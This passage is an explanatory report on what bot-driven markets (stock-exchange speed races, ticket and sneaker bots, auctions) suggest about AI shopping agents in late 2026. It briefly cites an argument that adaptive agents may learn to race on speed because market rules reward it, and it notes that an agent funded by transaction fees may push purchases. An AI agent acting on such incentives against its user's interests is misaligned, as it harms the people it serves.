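# What bot-dominated markets predict about economies of competing AI agents

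## Bots, AI agents and the markets they compete in

Software has competed with software in markets for decades. On stock exchanges, trading algorithms post and withdraw prices without a person deciding on each one. Bots compete to buy concert tickets and limited-edition sneakers, and they place bids in the closing seconds of online auctions. More recently, large technology companies have begun offering the public AI agents that take an instruction in ordinary language, search the web and go as far as the checkout. The older markets may hint at what happens when many such agents try to buy the same thing. The comparison holds only in part, so the terms need some care.

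In this report, a bot is a program that trades, buys or bids automatically by following fixed rules. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to search, compare, negotiate or pay on behalf of a person or company.

### Three ways to sell something

Most stock exchanges keep an order book, a list of every standing offer to buy or sell shares. Suppose Ann offers 100 shares at $10.02, Ben offers 100 at the same price a moment later, and Carla offers 100 at $10.03. Someone then sends an order to buy 150 shares immediately. The exchange fills it from the cheapest offers first and, when prices tie, from the oldest first, a rule called price-time priority. Ann sells all 100 of her shares, Ben sells 50 and Carla sells none. Ann sold more than Ben only because her offer arrived earlier.

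The spread is the gap between the lowest price at which a trader can buy a share and the highest price at which they can sell one. If those prices are $10.02 and $10.00, the spread is two cents, and anyone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses that amount. Traders who keep offers to both buy and sell in the order book hope to earn the spread.

Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's or agent's response reaching the market. Suppose news makes a share worth $10.10. Ann tries to withdraw her offer to sell at $10.02, but her message takes eight milliseconds to arrive and a rival's order to buy takes five. The rival gains $8 by buying 100 shares at eight cents below their value, and Ann is $8 worse off than if she had withdrawn in time. With a latency of four milliseconds, she would have avoided this loss. Trading against an outdated quote in this way is called picking off.

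Shops and box offices mostly work differently. The seller posts a price and serves whoever comes first. Suppose 100 tickets are on sale at $50 each and 300 fans want one, but exactly 100 of those fans would pay $120 or more. A price of $120 would roughly match supply and demand, but at $50 the tickets run out while many willing buyers are still waiting, and anyone who got one can resell it for about $70 more than they paid. Sellers sometimes set such prices deliberately, and restaurants do much the same when they charge nothing for reservations.

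In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only what the runner-up bid. Online auction sites often use a similar system called proxy bidding, in which each bidder enters a secret maximum and the site automatically raises their visible bid just enough to stay ahead. If Alice enters $80, Bob enters $60 and bids rise in steps of $1, Alice wins at $61. She had no reason to enter less than $80, because the price she pays depends on Bob's maximum and hers only determines whether she wins. In this simple version, she also gains nothing from being fast. These conclusions don't hold as neatly in real auctions with a fixed deadline.

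### The prize, and why rivals may spend all of it

The prize, which economists call a rent, is the gain that goes to whoever wins a contested trade or good. Ann's outdated offer carried a prize of $8, and the underpriced tickets carried one of about $7,000 (a gain of $70 on each of 100 tickets). Alice also gained $19, but Bob could not have taken that from her by being quicker. He would have had to pay more than the item was worth to him.

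Rivals competing for a prize may together spend about as much as it is worth. In the ticket sale, suppose that competing seriously costs each reseller $400 in software and accounts, and that all resellers are equally good at it. Ten resellers can expect $700 each, a profit of $300, so an eleventh joins. Resellers keep joining until there are 17, who can expect about $412 each. An eighteenth would lower that to $389, less than the $400 cost. The 17 resellers together spend $6,800 competing for $7,000.

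Much the same happens when the number of rivals is fixed and each chooses how much to spend. Suppose the prize is worth V and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rival who spends x while the others together spend Y has an expected profit of V·x/(x + Y) − x. Another dollar is worth spending as long as V·Y/(x + Y)² is greater than 1. In equilibrium, n identical rivals each spend V(n − 1)/n², or V(n − 1)/n in total. Their spending uses up half the value of the prize when there are two rivals and 90% when there are ten.

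A speed race, where the earliest request wins, is harsher than this because a small lead takes the whole prize instead of slightly improving the odds. If one rival predictably spent less than the prize's value, V, another could win by spending slightly more. In the standard model with identical rivals, each therefore varies its spending unpredictably, and their total spending averages V.

A firm that can buy speed more cheaply than its rivals keeps part of the prize as profit instead of spending it all on the race, and so does a small group that newcomers cannot join. If the promoter had auctioned the tickets, competition among buyers would have raised the promoter's revenue. In a speed race, they compete by spending on servers and programmers, which does not increase the number of tickets.

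### What separates an AI agent from a bot

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a conceptual paper written mostly at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) single out autonomy as a key difference between modern AI agents and earlier, more specialised systems. They describe high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, as far simpler than the agents they have in mind.

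For a forecaster, the main difference is that a bot's behavior is easier to predict. The owner of a bot can read its rules and work out what it will do when a ticket appears at $50. An AI agent told to "get me a good seat, not too expensive" has to interpret the request. It may pick another date or give up, and its owner has to test it to find out which. The same flexibility often lets an agent cope with a redesigned web page that would stop a simple bot.

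In one scenario in the paper, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. Each knows its user's wider preferences. One user cares more about the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants could bid against each other, or one could give way in return for a virtual currency, which it could spend on a request that matters more to its user. A bot that only follows the rule "book this room" can't make that trade. If agents did this reliably, they would settle by negotiation some contests that bots settle by speed.

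Tomašev and colleagues also expect pressure towards "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants haggle faster and faster to get their users better deals. They suggest that one could regard the extra computing as effort put into reconciling people's preferences. That seems generous. Some of the computing might serve that purpose, as in the beach example, but when two users want the same room, more haggling only decides who gets it, and the cost of the computing looks like the resellers' $6,800. The paper reports no experiment showing which case is more common.

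Software also differs in whom it buys for. A reseller's bot buys as many tickets as it can, because each one brings in another $70, while an agent whose user wants two tickets for Saturday stops after buying two. A limit of two per person hinders the reseller, who needs many accounts to get around it, but barely affects the user's agent. Even so, 300 well-behaved agents that all send requests the moment a sale opens can overload a site and shut out people who shop by hand.

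An agent that acts for its user may also serve other interests. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news item drawn from the newsletter Platformer, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company will fund its free agent by taking a cut of transactions. Meta will therefore earn more when the agent buys than when it advises waiting.

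### Consumer agents in late 2026

That agent is Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant with its own browser on a remote computer. It fills out forms, negotiates for its user and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which creates a one-time card number for the purchase. By 22 September, Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*.

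OpenAI followed at the end of September with Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, and in November added ChatGPT Wallet so they could pay. On 2 December it opened Dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan, and Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Plus users in the United States were getting Wallet as well. Instinct, a personal agent that people reach by text message, had caught on in Silicon Valley before Dots appeared. Yang writes in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Instinct and Muse are starting to gain traction in shopping. A Taiwanese news report, *AI 購物代理掀零售洗牌 亞馬遜等巨頭設防線阻擋爬蟲結帳* (何, 2026), lists Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, among the agents that can search across shops, compare prices or check out. Some retailers, including Amazon, block such agents, as Marketplace reported in *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026).

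For the most part, these agents do not yet pay without the user's approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Muse also stops for approval. In Britain, shoppers must approve each purchase separately even if they have saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). At least one arrangement is looser. 何 reports that Muse users at Walmart can choose between approving each transaction and setting a spending cap.

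Waiting for a person to approve the total on a phone slows an agent by seconds, perhaps minutes, and a ticket bot has no such delay. As long as this approval is required, consumer agents are poorly placed to beat bots to scarce goods, except on sites that hold an item in the basket while the buyer confirms. The requirement may not last. In the statement Steele quotes, OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time that they approve beforehand.

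Payment data show that shopping by AI agents is at an early stage. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites New York Times figures that Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, compared with $40 billion in payments of every kind over the same days of 2025. That is about one dollar in 2,000, though the two figures come from different years and agents can also pay by other routes. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, replied that the technology was three months old and that its users seemed to be coming back. 何 cites Tedeschi as saying that agent transactions through Link on Black Friday were double those of a week earlier.

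Visits by agents have grown much faster than might be expected from that sales figure. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, which sells tools for verifying shopping agents, measured a hundredfold rise in agent traffic in the 45 days after the release of agents such as Instinct and Muse. Cheq has a commercial interest in reporting a large rise, and agents were still a small fraction of total traffic. But agents can crowd a site well before they account for much of its revenue.

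Surveys give very different answers depending on what they ask. The National Retail Federation, an American trade body, found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping, as Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, reported. That covers any use at all, including asking a chatbot for gift ideas. Willingness to hand over money is much lower:

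| Reported by | Finding |
|---|---|
| Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* | 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task; 23% trust it to handle transactions |
| Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, from a Vogue Business survey | 31% would outsource shopping to an agent; 72% would not share card details |
| 何, from a Salesforce survey | 12% have used Muse; among users of agents, 19% let the agent pay on its own and 27% complain that it bought something over budget |
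| 何, from Gartner research | 11% would hand spending decisions to an algorithm |

The 19% is hard to reconcile with products that ask for approval every time. Some respondents may use spending caps like Walmart's or agents from smaller companies, and others may count a quick tap on "approve" as letting the agent pay. The respondents were describing their attitudes and habits in the first months of a new product, and a forecast that depends on people keeping control of payments should say so.

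### Six questions, in order

One way to forecast a particular market is to answer six questions in order. The order matters because a rule that fixes the wrong problem can make things worse, and one cannot tell which problem a market has without knowing what its participants are competing for. The ticket sale is again the example.

1. What is the prize? Here it is about $7,000. The estimate comes first because it limits what sensible rivals will spend. If the promoter had priced the tickets at $118, few people would bother to write a bot.
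2. What wins it? In a first-come sale, the earliest request does, along with the number of accounts that send one. Elsewhere it may be the highest bid or the better negotiator. Rivals put their money into whatever wins.
3. Do rivals react alike? A thousand programs that respond to the same signal in the same way can cause a rush, or a price swing, that no single one of them could. Agents deserve particular suspicion on this point, since one company's model may be acting for a great many competing customers.
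4. Do AI agents behave as bots did? A resale bot tries for every ticket. An agent might buy two, accept a different date or wait for its user's fingerprint. The record of older markets is a guide only as far as the behaviour matches, and experiments have to establish how far that is.
5. Which rule would change the outcome? Drawing lots among everyone who applies within an hour would make speed worthless. It would also make each extra account more valuable, so a ballot without identity checks might just move the spending from servers to fake customers.
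6. Who controls the rule? The promoter or the ticket site would have to adopt the ballot. If the site also earns a fee every time a ticket changes hands, it may prefer the sale as it is.

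## Estimating what it is worth to be first: the speed race in stock trading

Ann lost $8 because a rival's order reached the exchange three milliseconds before her message. One such loss is trivial, but news moves share prices all day, and a trader who expects such losses will charge everyone else a little more to cover them. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) presents a model for calculating how much more. The model also gives the size of the prize for being first and how much firms will spend competing for it, so it is a good starting point for any market where the earliest request wins.

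### The model, step by step

The model's market trades one stock, whose value everyone can see. The value jumps up or down when news arrives and otherwise stays the same. Investors arrive at random times, each wanting to buy or sell one share immediately for reasons unrelated to the news. For example, a pension fund might have contributions to invest. The other participants are trading firms, which have equally fast equipment and see the news at the same instant.

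One of these firms posts quotes. If the share is worth $10, the firm offers to sell at slightly more than $10 and to buy at slightly less. Each quote differs from the true value by h, which is half the spread. The firm earns h from every investor, so if λ investors arrive each minute, it earns λh a minute.

Now suppose h is ten cents and news raises the value to $11. The firm's offer to sell at $10.10 is now 90 cents too low. Every other firm sends an order to buy at that price, while the quoting firm sends a message to withdraw the offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so one is first even if they all left at the same moment and travelled equally fast. Each of the N firms in the race has a one-in-N chance of being processed first, so the quoting firm avoids the loss only one time in N.

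Let μ be the number of jumps per minute. Let L(h) be the average amount by which a jump exceeds the half-spread, counting jumps smaller than h as zero because nobody gains by trading on them. If staying fast costs each firm c a minute, expected profits per minute are:

- for the quoting firm, λh − μL(h)·(N − 1)/N − c
- for each of the others, μL(h)/N − c

Firms can switch between these roles, so in equilibrium both must be equally profitable. Setting the two profits equal gives λh = μL(h), which means that the arrival rate of investors times the half-spread equals the jump rate times the expected loss per jump. Investors therefore pay for every outdated quote, including those the quoting firm withdraws in time. This is because a firm that posts quotes gives up its chance to pick off another firm's, and it won't do so unless the spread compensates for that too.

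As with the ticket resellers, firms keep joining until there is nothing left to gain, which happens when μL(h)/N = c. Multiplying both sides by N gives the firms' total spending on speed, and the whole result fits on one line:

λh = μL(h) = Nc

The amount investors pay equals the prize, and the prize equals the spending on speed.

In an example where nine investors trade each minute and the stock's value jumps by $1 once a minute, 9h = 1 − h, so the half-spread h is $0.10 and the prize is $0.90 a minute. If staying fast costs each firm $0.15 a minute, the prize covers the costs of six firms. Each minute, the quoting firm takes in $0.90 from investors, loses an average of $0.75 to its five rivals and spends the remaining $0.15 on speed. Each rival wins $0.90 about once every six minutes, which just covers its own $0.15 a minute. Together, the six firms spend the whole prize on cables, servers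 and programmers' salaries.

Nobody in this market has secret information and quoting has no other costs, so without the race, competition would push the spread to zero. Older theories explained spreads largely by the risk of trading with someone who knows more. Budish and colleagues showed that news everyone sees at once can also produce a spread if the exchange handles requests one by one.

### Why faster equipment leaves the prize alone

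The equation that sets the half-spread does not include speed. Suppose all six firms replace equipment that reacts in ten milliseconds with equipment that reacts in ten microseconds (a microsecond is a millionth of a second). The race now ends a thousand times sooner, but the value still jumps once a minute, the old quote is still off by 90 cents, and one firm still reaches it first. If the new equipment doubles each firm's cost of competing to $0.30 a minute, three firms drop out and the remaining three together spend $0.90 a minute, the same as all six did before.

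Firms upgrade because a firm that does so before its rivals gains for a while. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, describes the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. The firms would be better off if they all stayed slow, but any firm that stays slow alone loses its quotes to the others.

Changing the other numbers in the example does affect the prize:

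| Investors per minute | Jumps | Half-spread | Prize per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $1, once a minute | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 18 | $1, once a minute | $0.05 | $0.95 |
| 9 | $1, twice a minute | $0.18 | $1.64 |
| 9 | $2, once a minute | $0.20 | $1.80 |

Doubling the number of investors nearly halves what each one pays, but the prize for being first rises slightly, because a narrower spread leaves an outdated quote further from the stock's new value. The prize depends mostly on how often public news arrives and how far it moves the value. Someone forecasting a speed race should therefore estimate these two quantities before considering hardware.

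### Seven years of futures and funds

Two securities that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, provide a real example. One is a futures contract traded in Chicago, and the other is a fund traded in New York that holds the shares in the index. Their prices move almost together over a minute but often don't over a few milliseconds, because news of a price change in Chicago takes time to reach New York, and the fund's quotes are out of date until it arrives.

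Budish and colleagues measured these gaps from 2005 to 2011. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, so firms had to be more than ten times faster to capture it. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 on a futures contract worth roughly $60,000. Opportunities became more common in turbulent markets, but competition did not eliminate them.

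The pattern fits the model and is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition in speed gradually removes the profit. But Budish and colleagues' estimate of about $75 million a year covers only one pair of securities, and there is no obvious way to get from it to a total for all shares. Other researchers added up price differences between exchanges, but those sums can only be upper bounds, because a difference may vanish before any signal could travel from one exchange to the other.

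### Finding the losers in London's records

These studies had no record of firms trying and failing to trade. An exchange's order book changes when someone posts a quote, withdraws one or trades, but not when a firm tries to buy at an outdated price and arrives too late. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the American research organisation NBER, likens the usual data to seeing only the winner of a race, which makes it hard to tell that there was a race.

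The exchange can tell who lost a race, because it sends the loser a message. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used those messages in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Britain's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had the legal power to demand them from the London Stock Exchange, and obtained about 2.2 billion messages covering 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and the 350 largest British companies on the exchange.

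Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when four things were true:

1. At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
2. At least one of them was trying to trade. The others could be trying to trade or to withdraw a quote.
3. At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
4. They acted at the same time.

The last condition is hard to apply because no two messages arrive at exactly the same time if the clock is precise enough. Aquilina and colleagues treated two messages as simultaneous if the second arrived too soon after the first to be a reaction to it. The exchange typically needed about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the outcome, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more to respond to that report. For example, a message that arrived 100 microseconds after the first could not be a response to it, so both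 senders were probably responding to the same earlier news. The cut-off averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, or about one a minute. For the next 250 companies, the average was 70 a day. Coincidence does not explain the FTSE 100 figure. If relevant messages arrived at random, two would fall within 500 microseconds of each other on the same side of the order book fewer than four times a day for a typical FTSE 100 share.

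Most commonly, the winner of a race beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because the exchange's computers happened to pass a rival's message along more quickly. Races in a FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day, and 22% of the day's trading by value took place in that time.

The average race was worth only about £2. When Aquilina and colleagues valued the trade a second later, the winner had lost money in about a fifth of races, which never happens in the model. The firms were therefore acting on signals that were good but not perfect.

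### Who wins, and who had posted the quotes

Six firms won 82% of the FTSE 100 races and accounted for more than 80% of the losses, which is consistent with their being equally matched and finishing in an order that is partly luck. The average race had only about three participants.

Firms trying to withdraw their own quotes won only about one race in ten. Racers were mostly competing to trade against a slower participant's quote. Participants outside the top six firms had posted 58%, by value, of the quotes that racers traded against. Four of the top six took about five times as much liquidity in races as they supplied.

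The example above shows why slower firms might keep posting quotes. A firm that spends nothing on speed takes in $0.90 a minute from investors. It loses every race, which costs it the same amount, so it breaks even, as the fast firms do. Aquilina and colleagues prove a general version of this. In London, slower firms made a small profit on their quotes outside races and lost money on them during races. The fastest six firms did too, and their losses on quotes that racers hit were nearly as large in proportion.

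Because so few firms could compete in London, they probably kept some of the prize as profit. Some of it also went to exchanges that sell faster connections. The study measured the prize but not what firms spent on speed, so it is unknown how much of the money was wasted.

### What the races cost investors

Aquilina and colleagues divided the profits from races by the value of all trading outside races and got 0.53 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). At that rate, an investor who trades £1 million loses about £53 to the races, which is negligible for someone saving for retirement. If other exchanges resemble London, race profits across the world's stock exchanges total roughly $5 billion a year, with estimates ranging from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

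Another measure of the cost is how much narrower spreads would be without races. The simple model would give a reduction of 100%, but real quoting firms also face traders with private information. The model can include them by adding a second $1 jump each minute that only one trader knows about, while keeping the nine investors and the public $1 jump once a minute. The quoting firm then has two jumps a minute to cover, so 9h = 2(1 − h) and the half-spread is about 18 cents. If a new rule eliminated the race, 9h = 1 − h would apply again and the half-spread would fall to 10 cents, a reduction of 45%.

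We can calculate the same 45% from observable amounts, which is useful because nobody can observe an exchange with its races removed. In the example, race profits are 82 cents a minute, and the ten traders outside races (nine investors and the one with private information) pay a total of $1.82 in half-spreads. Dividing 82 cents by $1.82 gives 45%. The same calculation for London divides 0.53 basis points by a little more than 3, which gives about 17%.

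This figure is more fragile than it looks. It depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| What counts as a race | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of all trading | Implied fall in the cost of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more participants within 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 or more, too close together to be reacting | 229 | 12% | 10% |
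| 2 or more, too close together to be reacting (main estimate) | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| 2 or more within 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 28% |
| 2 or more within 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

A 3-millisecond window includes slower firms that were racing, but it can also include firms that saw the first trade and followed it. The main estimate avoids most of that error and probably misses some races as a result. It also leaves out firms that saw they were too late and sent nothing. A fair reading seems to be about a sixth, and possibly a good deal more.

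The journalist Michael Lewis called the stock market rigged. A lobbyist for high-frequency traders replied that widespread picking off was a myth. Aquilina and colleagues partly support both views, since the cost per trade is tiny but a few firms collect a great deal of money from it. The data are from 2015, and equipment has become faster since, though under the model this should not have changed the prize much. Within the sample, daily race profits closely tracked trading volume.

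### The case that fast trading helps investors

Algorithms may have saved investors more than the races cost them. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Before 2003, a specialist sent out the current best prices for each stock by hand. The exchange then introduced software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Algorithms could see the effects of their orders much sooner, and algorithmic trading increased.

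The study is convincing because the exchange made the change a few shares at a time. Algorithms might just prefer shares that are already cheap to trade, so a simple comparison showing narrower spreads in shares with more algorithmic trading would not establish the cause. But if spreads narrowed in each group of shares as the software arrived, the increase in algorithmic trading was the likely cause. Spreads did narrow for large companies. Traders who posted quotes also lost less to better-informed counterparties. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), the quotes themselves became more informative, so trades played a smaller part in updating prices.

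Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) add evidence about price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what people know. According to Aldridge's summary, they found that high-frequency traders buy and sell in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. If a large sale pushes a $10 share down to $9.95 although its value hasn't changed, a fast trader buys and helps the price recover. If good news makes the share worth $10.10, the fast trader also buys, and the price reaches $10.10 sooner.

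These findings are consistent with the London results because the two studies make different comparisons. Hendershott and colleagues compared a market that had more algorithms with one that had fewer and where people still updated quotes by hand. Aquilina and colleagues compared an algorithmic exchange with a hypothetical version of it that has no races. For example, a dealer working by hand might have to charge 15 cents, while software can do the job for 10, of which 2 cents cover losses in races. Investors would then pay 5 cents less than they used to, but 2 cents more than they would without races. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the switch to electronic markets made trading cheaper for investors, and note that most of the fall in costs came early in that switch, by the mid-2000s.

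Early gains in speed also had a different effect from later ones. Once Ann can withdraw an outdated offer in time, she can quote a narrower spread. After her rivals have made the same improvement, she loses that advantage.

The findings on price discovery are compatible with picking off for a simpler reason. The rival who buys Ann's shares at $10.02 just before everyone agrees that they are worth $10.10 is trading in the direction of a lasting price change, so that trader counts as helping price discovery as well as winning a race. The value of that help depends on how long the price would otherwise have stayed wrong. If the runner-up was ten microseconds behind, the winner corrected the price about ten microseconds sooner, a difference that few, if any, investors would notice.

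### When AI agents would join a race

The same race can happen outside an exchange. Suppose a band announces a concert, and a nearby hotel is still offering rooms at $150 that will sell for $250 once its owner hears the news. The hotel is in Ann's position, except that its quote may stay out of date for an hour. If enough agents watch for announcements like this, the hotel can watch for them too, or it can add a few dollars to the price of every room, every night, to cover its losses. Ordinary guests would then pay for the race through that markup, which is much like a half-spread.

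AI agents will compete on speed here only if the hotel accepts the earliest booking and its price lags behind news that several agents can see. The agent must also be able to pay without waiting for its user's approval, and the gain must cover the cost of trying, including cancellation fees. A non-refundable deposit works like a wider bid-ask spread because it makes small price errors not worth exploiting.

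An agent only has to be faster than its competitors. A language model may take several seconds to decide, which would be far too slow on an exchange, but the model of the race applies at any speed. If every other agent takes five seconds, one that takes four wins. When bots are competing for the same rooms, an agent would do better to decide in advance what it wants and have a simple bot send the request.

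A traveller who saves $100 on one room has little reason to pay for speed. The company that runs the traveller's agent might pay for faster servers, because it can spread the cost over millions of users and advertise that its agent gets the room. A consumer market would then look more like London's stock market, with a few large firms racing and many slower participants.

Agents may start racing without being told to. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that agents which adapt to their surroundings may learn whatever a market's rules reward, including speed. On this view, training an agent to behave well may not be enough if the rules keep rewarding it for doing something else. No experiment backs the argument, but it describes a real possibility for agents that learn from which requests succeed. An agent that doesn't learn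 between tasks would not pick up racing this way.

Aldridge points out that open standards now exist for connecting agents to tools, for payments and for identity, but none specifies who gets a resource when many agents want it. A platform that adopts these standards without considering that question will probably serve requests in order of arrival, because ordinary web servers do, and this would unintentionally create a speed race.

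When agents negotiate, capability may matter more than speed. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Companies competing for better deals would spend on larger models and more computing. The log method below would not detect this competition, because a bad deal doesn't produce a failed request.

### Estimating the cost from a platform's logs

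The London method needs little that a booking site or marketplace could not record. For a site that sells to AI agents it might go like this:

1. Keep every request, including the failures. Record the item, the price, the account, the outcome and the time at which the request reached the platform's outermost server. Use one clock throughout. A log of completed sales is no use here, for the same reason that an order book wasn't.
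2. Set the window for "the same time". Add the time the site takes to show that an item has gone to the fastest reaction one sees from any agent. If those are 0.5 and 0.3 seconds, requests less than 0.8 seconds apart cannot be reactions to each other.
3. Count the contests. Look for two or more buyers who want the same item at the same price within the window, where at least one succeeds and one fails. Group accounts that belong to the same owner, or a reseller with fifty accounts will look like fifty rivals.
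4. Compare the count with chance. If requests for an item arrive at random at a rate of r per second, one expects about r² × w × D close pairs over a period of D seconds with a window of w seconds, as long as r × w is small. Use the rate from a busy period, because an average over the whole day makes coincidences look rarer than they are.
5. Value each contest. Subtract the price paid from what the item would fetch shortly afterwards, and keep the cases where the winner overpaid. In London, a valuation ten seconds later was late enough for most of the gain to show up in FTSE 100 shares. A hotel room might need a day.
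6. Add up the gains and divide by the value of sales outside contests. Then repeat the calculation with shorter and longer windows and report the whole range.

Suppose a site sells $2 million of hotel rooms a day. Each day it finds 1,000 contests over rooms that cost $200 on average, and the winners gain $9 each, for a total prize of $9,000. Sales outside contests come to $1.8 million, so the races cost the equivalent of 0.5% of those sales. If hotels on the site add 4% to their prices to cover losses and other costs of selling, guests outside contests pay $72,000 a day in markup. The prize is 12.5% of that, so by the arithmetic used for London, the markup would fall by about that much if the races stopped. This assumes that hotels compete hard enough to pass the saving on to guests, and a town's only hotel might keep it.

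For step 5, a share has a new market price within seconds, but a hotel room may never come up for sale again. The platform then has to estimate the room's value from similar rooms, and an error of a few dollars per room could easily be as large as the $9 it is trying to measure. It helps to begin with goods that people resell openly, because other people's prices are on record.

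## When prices are set too low: tickets, sneakers and restaurant tables

Concert tickets are one such good. Each has a face value, and soon after a popular show goes on sale, anyone can look up resellers' asking prices. Unlike an outdated share quote, a $50 ticket that would sell for $120 is underpriced from the moment it goes on sale, because the seller chose that price.

### How large the prize is, and why software gets it

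Suppose a seller offers Q tickets at price p, and p* is the price at which exactly Q people would buy. The prize is then about (p* − p) × Q. In the earlier example the prize is $7,000, and raising the ticket price to $100 would cut it to $2,000.

Adding tickets works less reliably. Suppose 100 of the 300 fans would pay $150 each and the other 200 would pay $80. If the band adds a second night, it has 200 tickets to sell, and the resale price has to fall to about $80 to find enough buyers. The prize is then $30 × 200, or $6,000, nearly as much as before. It disappears only if the band adds a third night, so that every fan can get a ticket.

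A first-come-first-served sale gives most of this prize to whoever has the best software. If the 300 fans each want one ticket and click "buy" at moments spread evenly over the first ten seconds, the tickets last a little over three seconds without bots. A reseller with 40 accounts, each buying two tickets within half a second, would get 80 of the 100 tickets, and the sale would end after about 0.7 seconds. A fan who clicked after one second, which is quick for a person, would then get nothing, but would have got a ticket without the reseller.

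### Why sellers accept a shortage

Sellers could end the contest by charging more, but many have reasons not to, one of which is that customers resent it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, and 82% called it unfair. A band that hopes to tour for decades may give up some revenue from a show to avoid that reaction.

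A full hall also brings in more drink and T-shirt sales. A promoter who sets prices months ahead may also misjudge demand. A sneaker company gets publicity when a shoe sells out in minutes. Restaurants could charge for a table at eight on a Saturday, but regular customers might take offence, and the owner needs them on quiet nights.

These reasons affect which remedy makes sense. If a band underprices tickets so that fans with little money can attend, raising the price to $120 would stop the bots but also exclude those fans.

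### What bots have done to ticket sales

*Obstructed View*, the New York Attorney General's 2016 report on ticket sales, found that in December 2014 a single bot bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden within a minute, although the seller advertised a limit of four per customer. By the end of the day, the bot's broker and one other broker together had more than 15,000 tickets to the band's North American shows.

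The same investigation found that less than half of the tickets for the biggest concerts went on general sale. Venues, artists and promoters kept some, and many more went to presales for groups such as holders of a particular credit card. Fans who find a show sold out in a minute may therefore blame bots for taking tickets that never went on general sale.

More recent evidence concerns the number of accounts as much as speed. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against a broker, Key Investment Group, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six per customer. That is an average of 5.6 tickets per account, which is below the limit. The case illustrates why a limit per account does little to stop a buyer who can open more accounts.

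In *The Eras Tour Onsale Explained* (2022), Ticketmaster reported 3.5 billion requests during the November presale for Swift's tour, four times its previous peak. It sold more than two million tickets that day, so it received up to 1,750 requests per ticket. Only fans with an access code could buy, but anyone could send a request, so the codes did not keep traffic away.

Ticketmaster could count the requests directly, but it is harder to determine how many came from bots. Fans without codes also tried to get in, and people with codes reloaded pages that had stopped responding. The company had a reason to emphasize the bots' role, since the alternative explanation was that it had prepared badly.

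Estimates of the money involved are rarer. Shearer (2026), in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, calculates that Americans pay $4.9 billion a year above face value for resold tickets and save $414 million on those that sell below it, a net cost of about $4.5 billion. The rest of the $11 billion in the title is service charges that Shearer considers excessive, which have little to do with bots. Shearer argues for a ban on resale above face value, and a higher estimate would support that case.

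Even taken at face value, the $4.5 billion is better read as a rough upper limit on the money automation can compete for in American ticketing than as an estimate of what bots cost. Brokers also get tickets by other means, such as season tickets, and have expenses that a markup must cover. The figure is, by coincidence, close to the worldwide estimate for stock-market races, but investors pay for those in hundredths of a percent, while one fan may pay an extra $70.

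### Does resale put tickets in better hands?

Economists often defend resale on the ground that it moves tickets to the people who want them most. With the valuations above, we can compare a sale in which 100 of the 300 fans get tickets by luck and cannot resell them with one in which 17 resellers take every ticket, charge $120 and spend the $6,800 calculated earlier:

| | Luck, no resale | Resellers take everything |
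|---|---|---|
| What the concert is worth to those who attend | $10,333 | $15,000 |
| Paid to the promoter | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Paid to resellers, above face value | $0 | $7,000 |
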